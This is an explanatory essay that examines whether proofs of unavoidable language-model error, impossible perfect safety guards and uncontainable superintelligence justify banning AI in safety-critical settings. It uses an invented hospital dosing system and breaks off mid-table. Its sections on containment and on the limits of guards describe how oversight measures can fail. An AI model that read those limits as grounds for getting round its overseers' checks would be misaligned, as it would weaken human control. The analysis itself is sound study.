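# Whether proofs of unavoidable AI error limit safe deployment

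## The claim that provable error limits deployment, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to continue a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their best-known kind of error is hallucination, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as "plausible yet incorrect statements" that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. Engineers have spent years reducing hallucinations, but some theorists have proved that nobody can eliminate them in a model meant to answer every kind of question. People disagree about what such a proof means for a hospital or a power station that wants to use a model.

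Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) write in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that without external aids, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". They call this a "direct corollary" of their result that every model trained only on examples of inputs and outputs will hallucinate when used as a general problem solver. Later surveys repeat the conclusion. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists it as an implication of the theorem without arguing for it separately.

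The phrase about external aids narrows the claim a good deal. Xu and colleagues name four aids: guardrails, which hold outputs to ethical and legal principles; fences, which are lists of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate; knowledge bases that the model can consult; and human control. They state that their central theorem does not apply to a model with a knowledge base, because such a model gets information about the right answers from outside its training examples. They leave open whether the aid works well enough on real tasks. ChatGPT could already use a search engine and a calculator when they wrote. Read literally, the ban covers a model without aids that answers from training alone. The ban is also slightly circular, since one of the aids, the fence, is already a ban on automation.

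### The inference as a chain of premises

Xu and colleagues do not set out the argument step by step, but it needs something like this:

1. Every computable model errs somewhere. For any model that a computer can run, there is some body of correct answers that the model fails to match.
2. The formal setting of the proof is part of the real world, so real models err too.
3. Errors in safety-critical decisions are unacceptable.
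4. So nobody may use a model unaided for such decisions.

It is a theorem that every computable model errs somewhere, but "somewhere" may not include the tasks a model is deployed for. The proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to disagree with the model. It does not show that the correct answers about medicine doses, for example, form such a set.

The same gap appears when the result is applied to the real world. In an e-mail quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the three researchers wrote that every language model will find some part of the real world impossible to learn, and will hallucinate there. Even if that is so, a hospital still needs to know whether the unlearnable part includes anything it will ask. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that the proof seemed accurate but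 was too broad to explain why particular false statements occur. He added that models also hallucinate on simple requests, and the theorem does not help explain those failures.

His remark is awkward for both sides. A model may be unfit for unsupervised medical work because of poor training data or bad guessing habits. The argument's conclusion would then be true, but the theorem would not support it. Xu and colleagues accept that computational limits are only one of many causes of hallucination.

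The premise that errors are unacceptable is a value judgement, and the argument needs a stronger version of it than their own wording, which says that errors in decisions about human life are "very likely to be unacceptable". Read strictly, the premise would also rule out doctors and pharmacists, since they make errors too. The sensible reading is that errors are unacceptable when they are too frequent or too grave. Applying that standard requires an error rate and a measure of harm, and a proof that a system errs somewhere provides neither. Xu and colleagues list among the limitations of their work that it offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective.

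### Three positions on what follows

On the strictest view, the proofs rule out unaided use of AI where safety is at stake, or even any use. Xu and colleagues object only to unaided use. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP and co-author of a related proof, told Wired "There is no way they can be reliable" and agreed that people should forget about AI agents running nuclear power plants.

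The opposite view is that the proofs have no practical bearing. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that such results "cannot explain practical issues" with language models. They prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero, even though infinitely many inputs still cause errors.

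A third view is that the proofs limit what a developer may promise but do not settle whether to deploy. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some rules about outputs, no filter can be perfect, and conclude that nobody may offer a general guarantee of perfection. They hold that judging whether a given deployment is safe enough requires further evidence, and warn that people can use an impossibility theorem "to justify a prohibition it does not entail".

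The strict position is somewhat weaker on closer reading. The proof behind Sikka's remark, set out in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), rests on a limit on computing time. For a prompt of N tokens (words or pieces of words), a standard model performs roughly N² × d operations per step, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. One small model always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, regardless of its content. Sikka and Sikka argue that a model will in general get a task wrong if the task needs more operations than the model performs. This is a reason for caution about tasks such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Calculating a dose by body weight takes only a multiplication or two, so the argument gives no reason to expect a mistake there. *Hallucination Stations* itself calls only for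 "extreme care" where accuracy matters, and Landymore also reports Sikka's concession that components built around a model can overcome its limits.

Suzuki and colleagues also concede that whether people can accept errors that are infinite in number but tiny in probability is no longer a mathematical question and can depend on the field of application. People may accept fewer such errors in medicine than in most other fields.

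Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions. Xu rejects several assumptions of the Singapore proof, including its infinite supply of inputs, since real models read and write texts of limited length. He still thinks error is inevitable, because the future may not resemble the data a model was trained on. This argument also applies to people, and is closer to the philosopher David Hume's doubts about induction than to a theorem about computers.

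### The terms, with an invented hospital

Much of this disagreement arises because the same words mean different things in proofs and in hospitals. An invented example helps keep their meanings fixed. A hospital has a system that answers 10,000 queries a day about medicine doses and gets 1 in 100 wrong, which makes 100 wrong answers a day, or 36,500 a year. None of these figures comes from a theorem. At first, nobody checks the answers.

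The *ground truth* is the rule that determines which outputs are correct for each input. If the input asks for the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11, the correct output is 101. A question about a drug dose may have more than one correct output, such as "500 mg twice a day" and "one 500 mg tablet, morning and evening". Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per input, so their definition would count one of those two answers as a mistake. Bowen Xu objects to this. The objection is fair, but it does not defeat the theorem, because Suzuki and colleagues prove a version in which each input has a set of acceptable outputs.

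A *model error* is an output that is not among the correct ones. *Hallucination* ordinarily means a plausible false statement, but in some proofs it means any model error. In the Singapore proof, a model counts as hallucinating if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training, so even a dose system that failed on only one bizarre query would qualify.

A function is *computable* if some program can work out its output for every input and always finishes. Addition is computable, and so is the behaviour of a language model, so theorems about computable functions apply to every model regardless of its design. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Many individual programs are easy to judge, but no single method can judge all of them correctly. Even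 when a question is decidable, a deployed language model may answer it wrongly. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives the example of arithmetic with addition only, where a correct method exists in principle.

The *worst case* is the input, or the ground truth, on which a system does worst, however rare it is. The *typical case* is performance averaged over the inputs that a deployment receives. A shop till that adds wrongly whenever a price has more than thirty digits fails on infinitely many inputs, but these are all rare edge cases, and it will never overcharge a customer because no real price is that long. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) moves from the worst case to the typical case without an argument when it describes a model's infinitely many failures as "not just rare edge cases".

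To talk about typical performance at all, someone has to state an *input distribution*, meaning how likely each input is to arrive in use. The *error rate* is then the share of inputs, drawn from that distribution, on which the system is wrong. Suzuki and colleagues write it as

HP_μ(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)),

which is the probability that the model h, on an input S drawn from the distribution μ, returns something outside the set of acceptable outputs F₀(S). Change μ and the figure changes, with no change in the model. Suppose that 500 of the hospital's daily queries concern newborns and that half of the 100 errors fall among them. The system is then wrong on 1 newborn query in 10 and on about 1 in 190 of the rest, and a maternity hospital that bought it on the strength of the overall figure would get a nasty surprise. The theorem of Xu and colleagues contains no μ. It is compatible with 100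 errors a day at the hospital, and with one in a century.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, but grants that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Both statements can be true, since a model that abstains leaves the question unanswered but asserts nothing false. Imamura distinguishes soundness from coverage. A system is *sound* if none of its definite answers is wrong, and it *covers* a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each of them. A system that always abstains is perfectly sound but covers nothing. In the hospital, the system might abstain on 300 hard queries a day and pass them to a pharmacist, which adds to the pharmacist's work. If 80 of the 100 errors would have been among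 those 300, the system now makes 20 errors in 9,700 answers, about 1 in 485.

Xu and colleagues also allow for abstention. They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but once it answers a question outside its training data, some ground truth makes that answer wrong. This is correct but has the same limit as before, because that ground truth need not be the hospital's.

A *guard* is a program that passes or blocks each output of a model. Amer and colleagues call a guard *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can easily meet either condition alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. The hospital could install a guard that blocks any dose above the listed maximum for the medicine. This guard would stop a tenfold overdose, but it would also pass a dose that is too low to work and block a specialist who has good reason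 to exceed the maximum.

### What a judge of the inference has to find out

Someone at the hospital who hears that "every model must err, so this system must not run unsupervised" can use these terms to ask for what the argument leaves out. Which inputs will the system receive, and does a proof or a test give reason to expect failure on any of them? Which ground truth applies, and who settles it when two pharmacists disagree? How often will the system err? The theorem cannot provide the figure of 1 in 100, which would have to come from measurement on queries like the hospital's own.

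Harm is harder to measure than the number of errors. A dose slightly below the ideal and a tenfold overdose each count as one of the 100 daily errors. Refusing to use the system also does harm if wards then wait hours for an answer or get a worse one from a tired colleague. Amer and colleagues ask policymakers to weigh the benefits a restriction withholds as well as the harms it prevents.

The remaining question is who or what catches the error before it reaches a patient. Xu and colleagues list human control among the aids that would lift their ban, but "human control" can mean very different arrangements. Amer and colleagues require an overseer to have the information, time and authority to refuse or revise what the system does. Checking all 10,000 answers at thirty seconds each would take about 83 hours of staff time every day.

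## What the proofs of unavoidable error cover

Xu and colleagues prove their theorem with a diagonal argument, which takes a list of models and builds a ground truth that disagrees with each model at least once. Georg Cantor used the method in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Four models and four inputs are enough to illustrate it.

### Four models and four inputs

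Suppose that every answer is a whole number, and that four invented models answer four inputs as follows.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **5** | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Model B | 6 | **3** | 9 | 1 |
| Model C | 6 | 4 | **8** | 1 |
| Model D | 6 | 4 | 9 | **0** |
| Ground truth X | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Ground truth Y | 6 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Adding one to the bold number in each column gives the ground truth X. Model A answered 5 to input 0, so the correct answer is 6. Model B answered 3 to input 1, so the correct answer is 4. Each model is now wrong on one input and right on the other three. With a million models and a million inputs, this method would still guarantee only one error per model.

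The table in the real proof is infinite. It has a column for every possible input text and, for each model, a row for every number of training examples the model has seen. A formula of Cantor's numbers all these rows in a single list, in which model 2 after three examples is row 18. More training only moves a model to another row, where the recipe has placed another error. This result is Theorem 1, and it holds for any list of models that a program can print out. All current language models belong to such a list because they run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

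Ground truth X can be computed. The correct answer to input 2, for example, is model C's output on that input plus one. A program written after the four models could therefore answer every input correctly, but that program isn't on the list.

One error might seem negligible, so Xu and colleagues prove Theorem 2. The correct answer to each input now has to differ from the answers of all the models down to the diagonal, so ground truth Y adds one to the largest of those answers. On input 2, models A, B and C answered 9, 9 and 8, so the correct answer is 10. Model A is then wrong from input 0 onwards, model B from input 1 onwards, and so on, which means that every model in the infinite table errs on all but a finite number of inputs.

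Where a model's guaranteed errors begin depends on its place in the list. If programs and inputs are both ordered from shortest to longest, a model whose program fills a gigabyte is so far down the list that its guaranteed errors begin only with inputs of about a gigabyte or more, roughly the text of a thousand novels. Someone could move that model to the top of the list, but that would produce a different ground truth, tailored to that model.

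Theorem 3 tailors the ground truth in the same way to any single computable model, however slow, using the model's training stages as the list.

### Which ground truth defeats the model

If hⱼ stands for the model h after j training examples, Theorem 3 reads:

for every h there is an f such that, at every stage j, hⱼ(s) ≠ f(s) for some input s.

The proof defines the ground truth f after the model is given, so f can be chosen to differ from the model's answers. A hospital has one ground truth for its doses, and it doesn't depend on the model's answers. To show that every dosing system must err, a theorem would have to fix the hospital's f first and then show that every model errs on it. No such proof is possible for a computable f, because Xu and colleagues count any program that always finishes as a possible language model, so a program that computes f is itself a model that never errs.

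They prove a more useful result in an appendix, "in defence for LLMs". For any list of computable ground truths that a program can print, some model can learn each one without error from a finite number of examples. Such a model can go through the list in order and answer with the first rule that fits all the examples it has seen so far. An example eventually contradicts each wrong rule listed before the right one, so the model moves past it. The hospital's dose rule is on such a list if it runs in polynomial time.

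Models can fail in practice at a task that some model can provably learn. Xu and colleagues gave five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one such task, which was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. The models did well on the first character, but none reliably found the fifth in strings of 256 characters or more. So neither the theorem nor its companion establishes whether a dose system is safe.

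In these proofs, a model hallucinates if it gives at least one wrong output at every stage of training, so "will hallucinate" means "will never become perfect". The definition is strict because one error at each stage is enough, but it is also lax. A model that would become perfect after another year of training does not hallucinate by this definition, even if the hospital installs it today and it gets half the doses wrong. Xu and colleagues confirm that a "hallucination-free" model can make any finite number of mistakes before it becomes perfect.

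*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* extends the result to practical applications on the basis that real language models are a subset of computable ones. That premise is true, and it implies that each real model gives wrong answers under some ground truth, but that ground truth need not be one that anyone uses.

Xu and colleagues try to close this gap with an example that looks more like ordinary life. Their Theorem 4 concerns orderings, which they describe as an abstraction of film rankings and the dates of events. After the model has learned how the first items compare, they add two new items, both ranked above all the old ones, and test whether the model can identify the lower of the two. They then define the correct order as the opposite of the model's answer, which is not how real film rankings come about.

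In an experiment accompanying the theorem, the same five models were given examples of the order of binary numbers, disguised with letters and a dollar sign, and were then tested on new comparisons. All five failed, which was a real weakness at the time. Theorem 4 predicts failure on an order that somebody constructs to make the model fail. It didn't predict this result, because numerical order is a fixed rule that a very simple program can apply.

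### The reply about general problem solvers

Xu and colleagues have a good answer to all this, which is that their claim is about "general problem solvers". They conclude that no single training procedure can produce an error-free model for *every* ground truth. That result is relevant to a company that sells a chatbot for every purpose, because the company cannot say which ground truth its product will face.

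The reply becomes stronger if users may describe any computer program and ask what it does. The correct answers then form a single ground truth that no program can compute, because it includes the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program will ever stop. Banerjee and colleagues (2024), whose title says we need to live with hallucination, take this route. According to Suzuki and colleagues, Banerjee's group constructs a concrete case of unavoidable hallucination by a reduction to the halting problem, and the proof again rests on a diagonal argument.

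Here the ground truth is fixed before any model is chosen, and every model errs on it. But the proof covers a narrower subject, questions about arbitrary programs, which don't include a nurse's question about paracetamol. The theorem is much closer to the work of a coding assistant that has to judge whether software can hang, though it doesn't establish how many of the programs the assistant encounters are hard to judge. Suzuki and colleagues warn that the implications of such theorems "need to be carefully discussed from practical viewpoints", and whether to "live with" hallucination in a given job is one such practical question.

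The exemption for models with a knowledge base doesn't cover every database. Xu and colleagues give similar credit to programmed rules, which they regard as more powerful than training examples. But a model joined to a fixed database is still a program, and they treat several models working together as essentially one model, so someone could put the combined system into the table and build a ground truth against it. The exemption holds only if the database draws its contents from the ground truth itself, because the proof then can't settle the system's answers first and choose the truth afterwards. A hospital formulary, the official list of medicines and doses, is a database of this sort. If the hospital defines the maximum dose as whatever the formulary lists, a ground truth that contradicts the formulary is no longer the hospital's. The system may still misread the formulary, but the theorem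 doesn't cover that kind of error.

Xu and colleagues seem to recognise how much remains open. They list as an open problem how to quantify the risk of hallucination, so that people can identify the problems on which models are safe to deploy despite it. That is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on unaided use in all safety-critical decisions.

### Proofs from computing time

Another family of proofs starts from the work that a task requires. If a task needs more steps than a model performs, the model cannot carry it out. Xu and colleagues use this idea to draw up a list of problems on which they expect hallucination:

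- Listing all strings of length n made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ of them, so merely writing the answer takes exponential time.
- Subset sum: given n whole numbers and a target, decide whether some of the numbers add up to the target.
- Satisfiability: given a formula built from n true-or-false variables, decide whether some choice of values makes it true.
- Entailment in first-order logic: decide whether one statement follows from another, where statements may use "all" and "some". This is undecidable, so extra computing time doesn't help.

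The guarantee for subset sum and satisfiability rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no polynomial-time method solves every instance of either problem. It follows that every polynomial-time model errs on infinitely many instances. (If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain a fast method that never fails.)

But hardness is a property of the whole class of instances, and individual instances can be trivial. For example, checking whether some of the numbers 3, 9, 14 and 20 add up to 23 is easy, because there are only sixteen combinations to try, and 3 and 20 work. Large instances can be easy too. If a million numbers are all even and the target is odd, the answer is no, because even numbers never add up to an odd one. The theorem implies that hard instances exist, mostly among the large ones. A department that schedules forty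 staff members would have to find out whether its own instances are among them.

The string-listing experiment shows how easily a failure can be credited to the wrong theorem. The two GPT-4 versions listed all strings made from two letters up to length 6 and failed at length 7, where the full answer is 128 strings, or 896 characters. Xu and colleagues present this as consistent with their list, though they call the early failure surprising. Exponential growth can't be the reason, because the answer was far shorter than the text the models could handle, so the failure points to some other weakness. The instructions also forbade the models to answer with a script, although a short script solves the task.

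### *Hallucination Stations* and its critics

Sikka and Sikka use a much tighter limit than polynomial time, the roughly N² × d operations a model performs on a prompt of N tokens. Their theorem is that the model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of size n, where n is smaller than N, with a complexity of n³ or higher.

Taken literally, this is false for short prompts. In the paper's own measurement, the model performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. The task size n for that prompt is at most 16, so n³ is at most 4,096 operations. For n³ to exceed N² × d, the prompt must contain more tokens than d, which is typically in the thousands.

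The proof cites the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that a sufficiently larger time allowance makes some additional problems solvable, but not that any particular task, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), is one of them. Matrix multiplication is an awkward example for Sikka and Sikka. The schoolbook method needs one million multiplications for two 100-by-100 matrices. Those matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million even before multiplying by d.

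They also claim that a model cannot work out how many sentences of length k are possible with n tokens, because listing them takes nᵏ steps. But counting them doesn't require listing them. The number is nᵏ, which is 1,024 for two tokens and length ten.

They also make a simpler point that still holds, which is that a short prompt can demand an enormous amount of work. A request to list every 60-letter string that uses only the letters A and B takes a few tokens to write and more than a billion billion lines to answer. No model or other computer will finish that in a reasonable time.

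Sikka and Sikka also use an unusual definition of error, which counts a right answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the required computation. That may be fair for a mathematician grading a proof. But how the model arrived at a correct dose makes no difference to the patient, and the hospital's definition would not count that dose as a model error.

Sikka and Sikka extend the argument to checking, and conclude that one AI agent cannot in general verify another's work on such tasks. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Comparing a proposed trip through 20 cities with every alternative means examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, but this assumes that the checker uses no precomputed bounds or other shortcuts. A standard exact method, which stores the best route through each subset of cities, needs roughly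 n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million, fewer than the operations in the 17-token run. A language model may still fail to find or check the route because it may not use the right method, but the operation count doesn't prove that it must fail. For other problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it; for example, confirming that 3 and 20 add up to 23 takes one addition.

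The most consequential dispute is whether the limit applies to "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't believe these models escape it, because each step still uses the same limited amount of computation and there are far too few steps for many hard tasks. They cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes over a million moves.

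*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives reason to doubt Sikka and Sikka's intuition. The tokens a model writes go back into its input, which gives it extra computing steps and a kind of memory. Depending on the resources, this can enlarge the set of tasks the model can compute. Under one theoretical construction, it permits universal computation, meaning anything that any computer can do. However, the written steps can be wrong, and the model may ignore them. The objection about the number of steps is sound for very large tasks, but it describes a limit that developers can raise. Sikka and Sikka more or less accept this when they say that several models together can "obviously" achieve more than one. A diagonal argument, by contrast, still applies to the enlarged system.

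The press debate of early 2026 included little of this detail. Landymore described the complexity ceiling as "pretty low". He says AI companies respond that filters outside the model can make errors rare enough for customers to trust it. He objects that hardly any popular chatbot admits uncertainty, even though OpenAI's researchers say models can. Both claims are about how often deployed systems go wrong, which cannot be determined by counting operations.

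### Never wrong, trusted and as capable as people

Most of the proofs so far show that a model must give wrong answers. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) allows the system to answer "don't know" to any question, and proves that it is then limited in another way. The result depends heavily on three definitions.

No system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once, under the following definitions. A system is *accurate* if, on every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it chooses its answers partly at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct. People *trust* the system if they all assume it is accurate. The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has a nonzero chance of solving any instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

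The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes another program P and a record of the AI system S's work on P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops. If so, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If S is accurate, G always stops, because G runs P only when S has certified that P stops. But S can never certify G itself. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. Anyone who trusts S can still prove in a few lines that G always stops, by assuming that S is accurate, and so can solve an instance that S cannot.

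The human advantage here depends partly on S being accurate, because the person's proof assumes it. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also show that retraining the system to handle G only leads to a new program built around the retrained system.

All three definitions are very strict. An accurate system never makes a false claim, the definition of trust excludes accepting a measured error rate such as 1 in 10,000, and a system that misses a single instance doesn't have human-level reasoning. Suppose the hospital's system answered every dose query correctly and said "don't know" when given G. It would fail the third definition, but staff on the wards would see no difference. The theorem is therefore compatible with a dose system that never errs, so it is poor support for a ban.

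Similar results hold when the theorem's assumptions are relaxed in some obvious ways. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version for finite networks, where the question is whether a path leads from one point to another. For any time limit T, there is a network of size T on which an accurate, trusted system that runs for slightly less than T steps must answer "don't know", even though a short proof shows that no path exists. They also show that a similar failure remains when, instead of being perfectly accurate, the system gives probabilities that may be off by as much as 0.25. They acknowledge that all these results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Their constructions make the system examine programs that refer to the system itself. They suggest that such self-reference may not be far-fetched for general-purpose AI. A plausible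 case would be a coding assistant that has to verify software which calls the same assistant, but dose queries don't involve this kind of self-reference.

### A checklist for reading such a theorem

Four questions separate most of these results from the conclusions that people draw from them.

1. In what order do the quantifiers come? "For every model there is a ground truth" lets the proof choose the truth after seeing the model. "There is a ground truth that defeats every model" is stronger, but it still has to be the ground truth of the intended use.
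2. What counts as an error? It may be one wrong output among infinitely many, a right answer reached in the wrong way, or a failure to match people on a single puzzle.
3. Are the inputs unlimited? If so, look for the size at which the guaranteed failures begin, and compare it with the longest query that the system will receive.
4. May the system abstain? If it may, the proof perhaps forces only silence on some questions, and somebody has to judge what that silence costs.

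*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) is a good test of the list because it sounds closer to what a hospital needs. In the paper, programs see examples from an unknown set of strings and must produce further strings from the same set. They may err infinitely often, as long as their error rate stays within a limit. Raising that limit lets programs handle more collections of such sets. For some collections, no limit is high enough, because for any program an adversary has a strategy that keeps the program from ever producing a correct string. The theorem lets the adversary choose this strategy to suit the program, so it doesn't show that AI is wrong every time. A hospital would have to ask whether its nurses choose their queries to make the program fail.

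## What the proofs that no perfect safety filter exists cover

Another family of theorems limits the guards that a hospital might use to stop every bad output from an imperfect model before anyone acts on it. These theorems fix the rule before the guard is chosen. For example, "No program that deletes patient records" is the same rule whichever guard a programmer writes, so nobody can object that the correct answers were defined to make a particular guard fail. The proofs rest on the halting problem, and what they cover depends on the kind of rule, the outputs that can occur and when the guard steps in.

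### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Turing's result that no program can decide halting has a short proof. Suppose a program called HALTS could correctly predict whether any given program ever stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs HALTS on its own code and does the opposite of what HALTS predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. HALTS is wrong about this program either way, so HALTS cannot exist.

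In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is whether a program will ever delete a patient record. A simple search can settle whether the program's text contains the word "delete", because that concerns its wording rather than its behaviour.

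The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with no access to the records and then deletes a record. The new program deletes a record exactly when P stops, so a checker that was always right about deletion would reveal whether P stops. It would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof also works for other behaviours. If doing nothing already satisfies the property, as with "never deletes a record", the same argument applies to the opposite property.

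Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions programs take, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

Even a short program that anyone can fully understand can be hard to certify as safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying this program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, though nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

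Pérez-Acle also proves that safe programs are harder to identify than unsafe ones. Somebody who watches a program for long enough will see it open the safe if it ever does, but no amount of watching can establish that it never will. No set of rules backed by checkable evidence can certify every safe program either. For some other requirements, such as that every customer must eventually get an answer, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and the answers already given don't prove that the next customer will get one.

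### Can a program decide whether another will harm people?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) could decide whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. They then describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then executes a harmful instruction. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the "containment problem".

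The paper's title is broader than its result, which is that no program can sort every harmful case from every harmless one. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and* lets it act otherwise. A strategy that never lets the machine act would keep everyone safe from its actions, but it fails the second half of the definition. The paper treats complete isolation separately, as an extreme that gives up the machine's benefits.

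They also concede that approximate solutions may be possible, and that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The 2016 draft by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues lacks this concession, which matters a great deal for deployment because an error rate that can be made as small as anyone likes is no reason to ban anything. The error rate could even be zero if a system only runs programs from a finite collection, since a checker could in principle be right about all of them.

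The Max Planck Society announced the result more bluntly, under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge worried that readers would take it as a refutation of safety research. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Some programs are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

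Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this point themselves. To show how hard containment would be, they discuss "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. When they wrote, nobody had been able to prove that about 40 of the machines with five internal states run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines, though the general problem is still undecidable.

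A more useful example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other software may do with a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a formal verification of seL4, meaning a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Amer and colleagues cite it to make the same distinction as CSER, between a proof about one system and a procedure that decides the correctness of every program. People who want to use a particular system need only a proof about that system. Such a proof does depend on the specification being the right one and on the hardware working as the proof assumes.

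Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that a machine able to tackle epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. It concedes that a complex program's consequences may still be very hard to predict in practice.

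The reply is correct about the theorem, but it is less reassuring for AI agents that write and run their own code. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that Python and the other general-purpose languages that agents use can express any computation. Engineers can study a kernel for years before they release it, but not a program that an agent wrote a second ago. *The Two Boundaries* concludes that anyone who governs such agents by analysing their programs is "attempting to do what Rice proved impossible in 1953". That goes too far, because Rice's theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program, and a checker can instead refuse whatever it can't verify.

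How much this restricts a system depends on which programs its job requires. Suppose the hospital's system writes a short program for each dose query, which looks up a medicine, multiplies by body weight and returns a number. None of these steps needs an open-ended loop. A program whose instructions never jump backwards always finishes, so a guard could admit only programs of that form and run each one in isolation to see what it does. The guard would refuse many harmless programs, but the wards don't need them. Pérez-Acle states the condition precisely, which is that a guard that always reaches a verdict can do its job if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

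### The theorem on exact guards

Most chatbot output is text for people to read, not programs. Amer and colleagues therefore state their result for outputs of any kind. A *policy* is a set B of forbidden outputs, and a guard sees the prompt as well as the output and always reaches a verdict. Their central theorem assumes that the model can emit any finite string of characters, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. It has two parts:

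- An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.
- If B is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a guard that passes everything permitted also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

Half of the first part is easy. If some program decides whether an output is in B, that program can serve as the guard.

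For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string w is forbidden. The guard takes a prompt and an output, and its verdict is reliable only if the model can give that output to that prompt. So the person runs the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it emits w. The search must end because the model can emit any string. The person then gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and the verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This works for every w, so B is decidable.

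The second part uses a table of corrections, like the argument about subset sum. If a guard misjudged only finitely many strings when given them with the prompts found by that search, adding a table of corrections would turn it into a program that decides B. No such program exists if B is undecidable, so the guard must make infinitely many mistakes. If it lets nothing forbidden through, all its mistakes must be permitted outputs that it blocks.

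The theorem applies even to a guard that is itself a powerful language model. A guard that makes random choices is still wrong with probability at least one half on some output. Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no program can correctly determine, for every guard, whether its code blocks all of those outputs. A regulator could still demand a proof for one particular guard, but could not automate the test for all guards.

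Everything now turns on which policies are decidable. These are the main cases, with an unrestricted model:

| What the policy forbids | Is an exact guard possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
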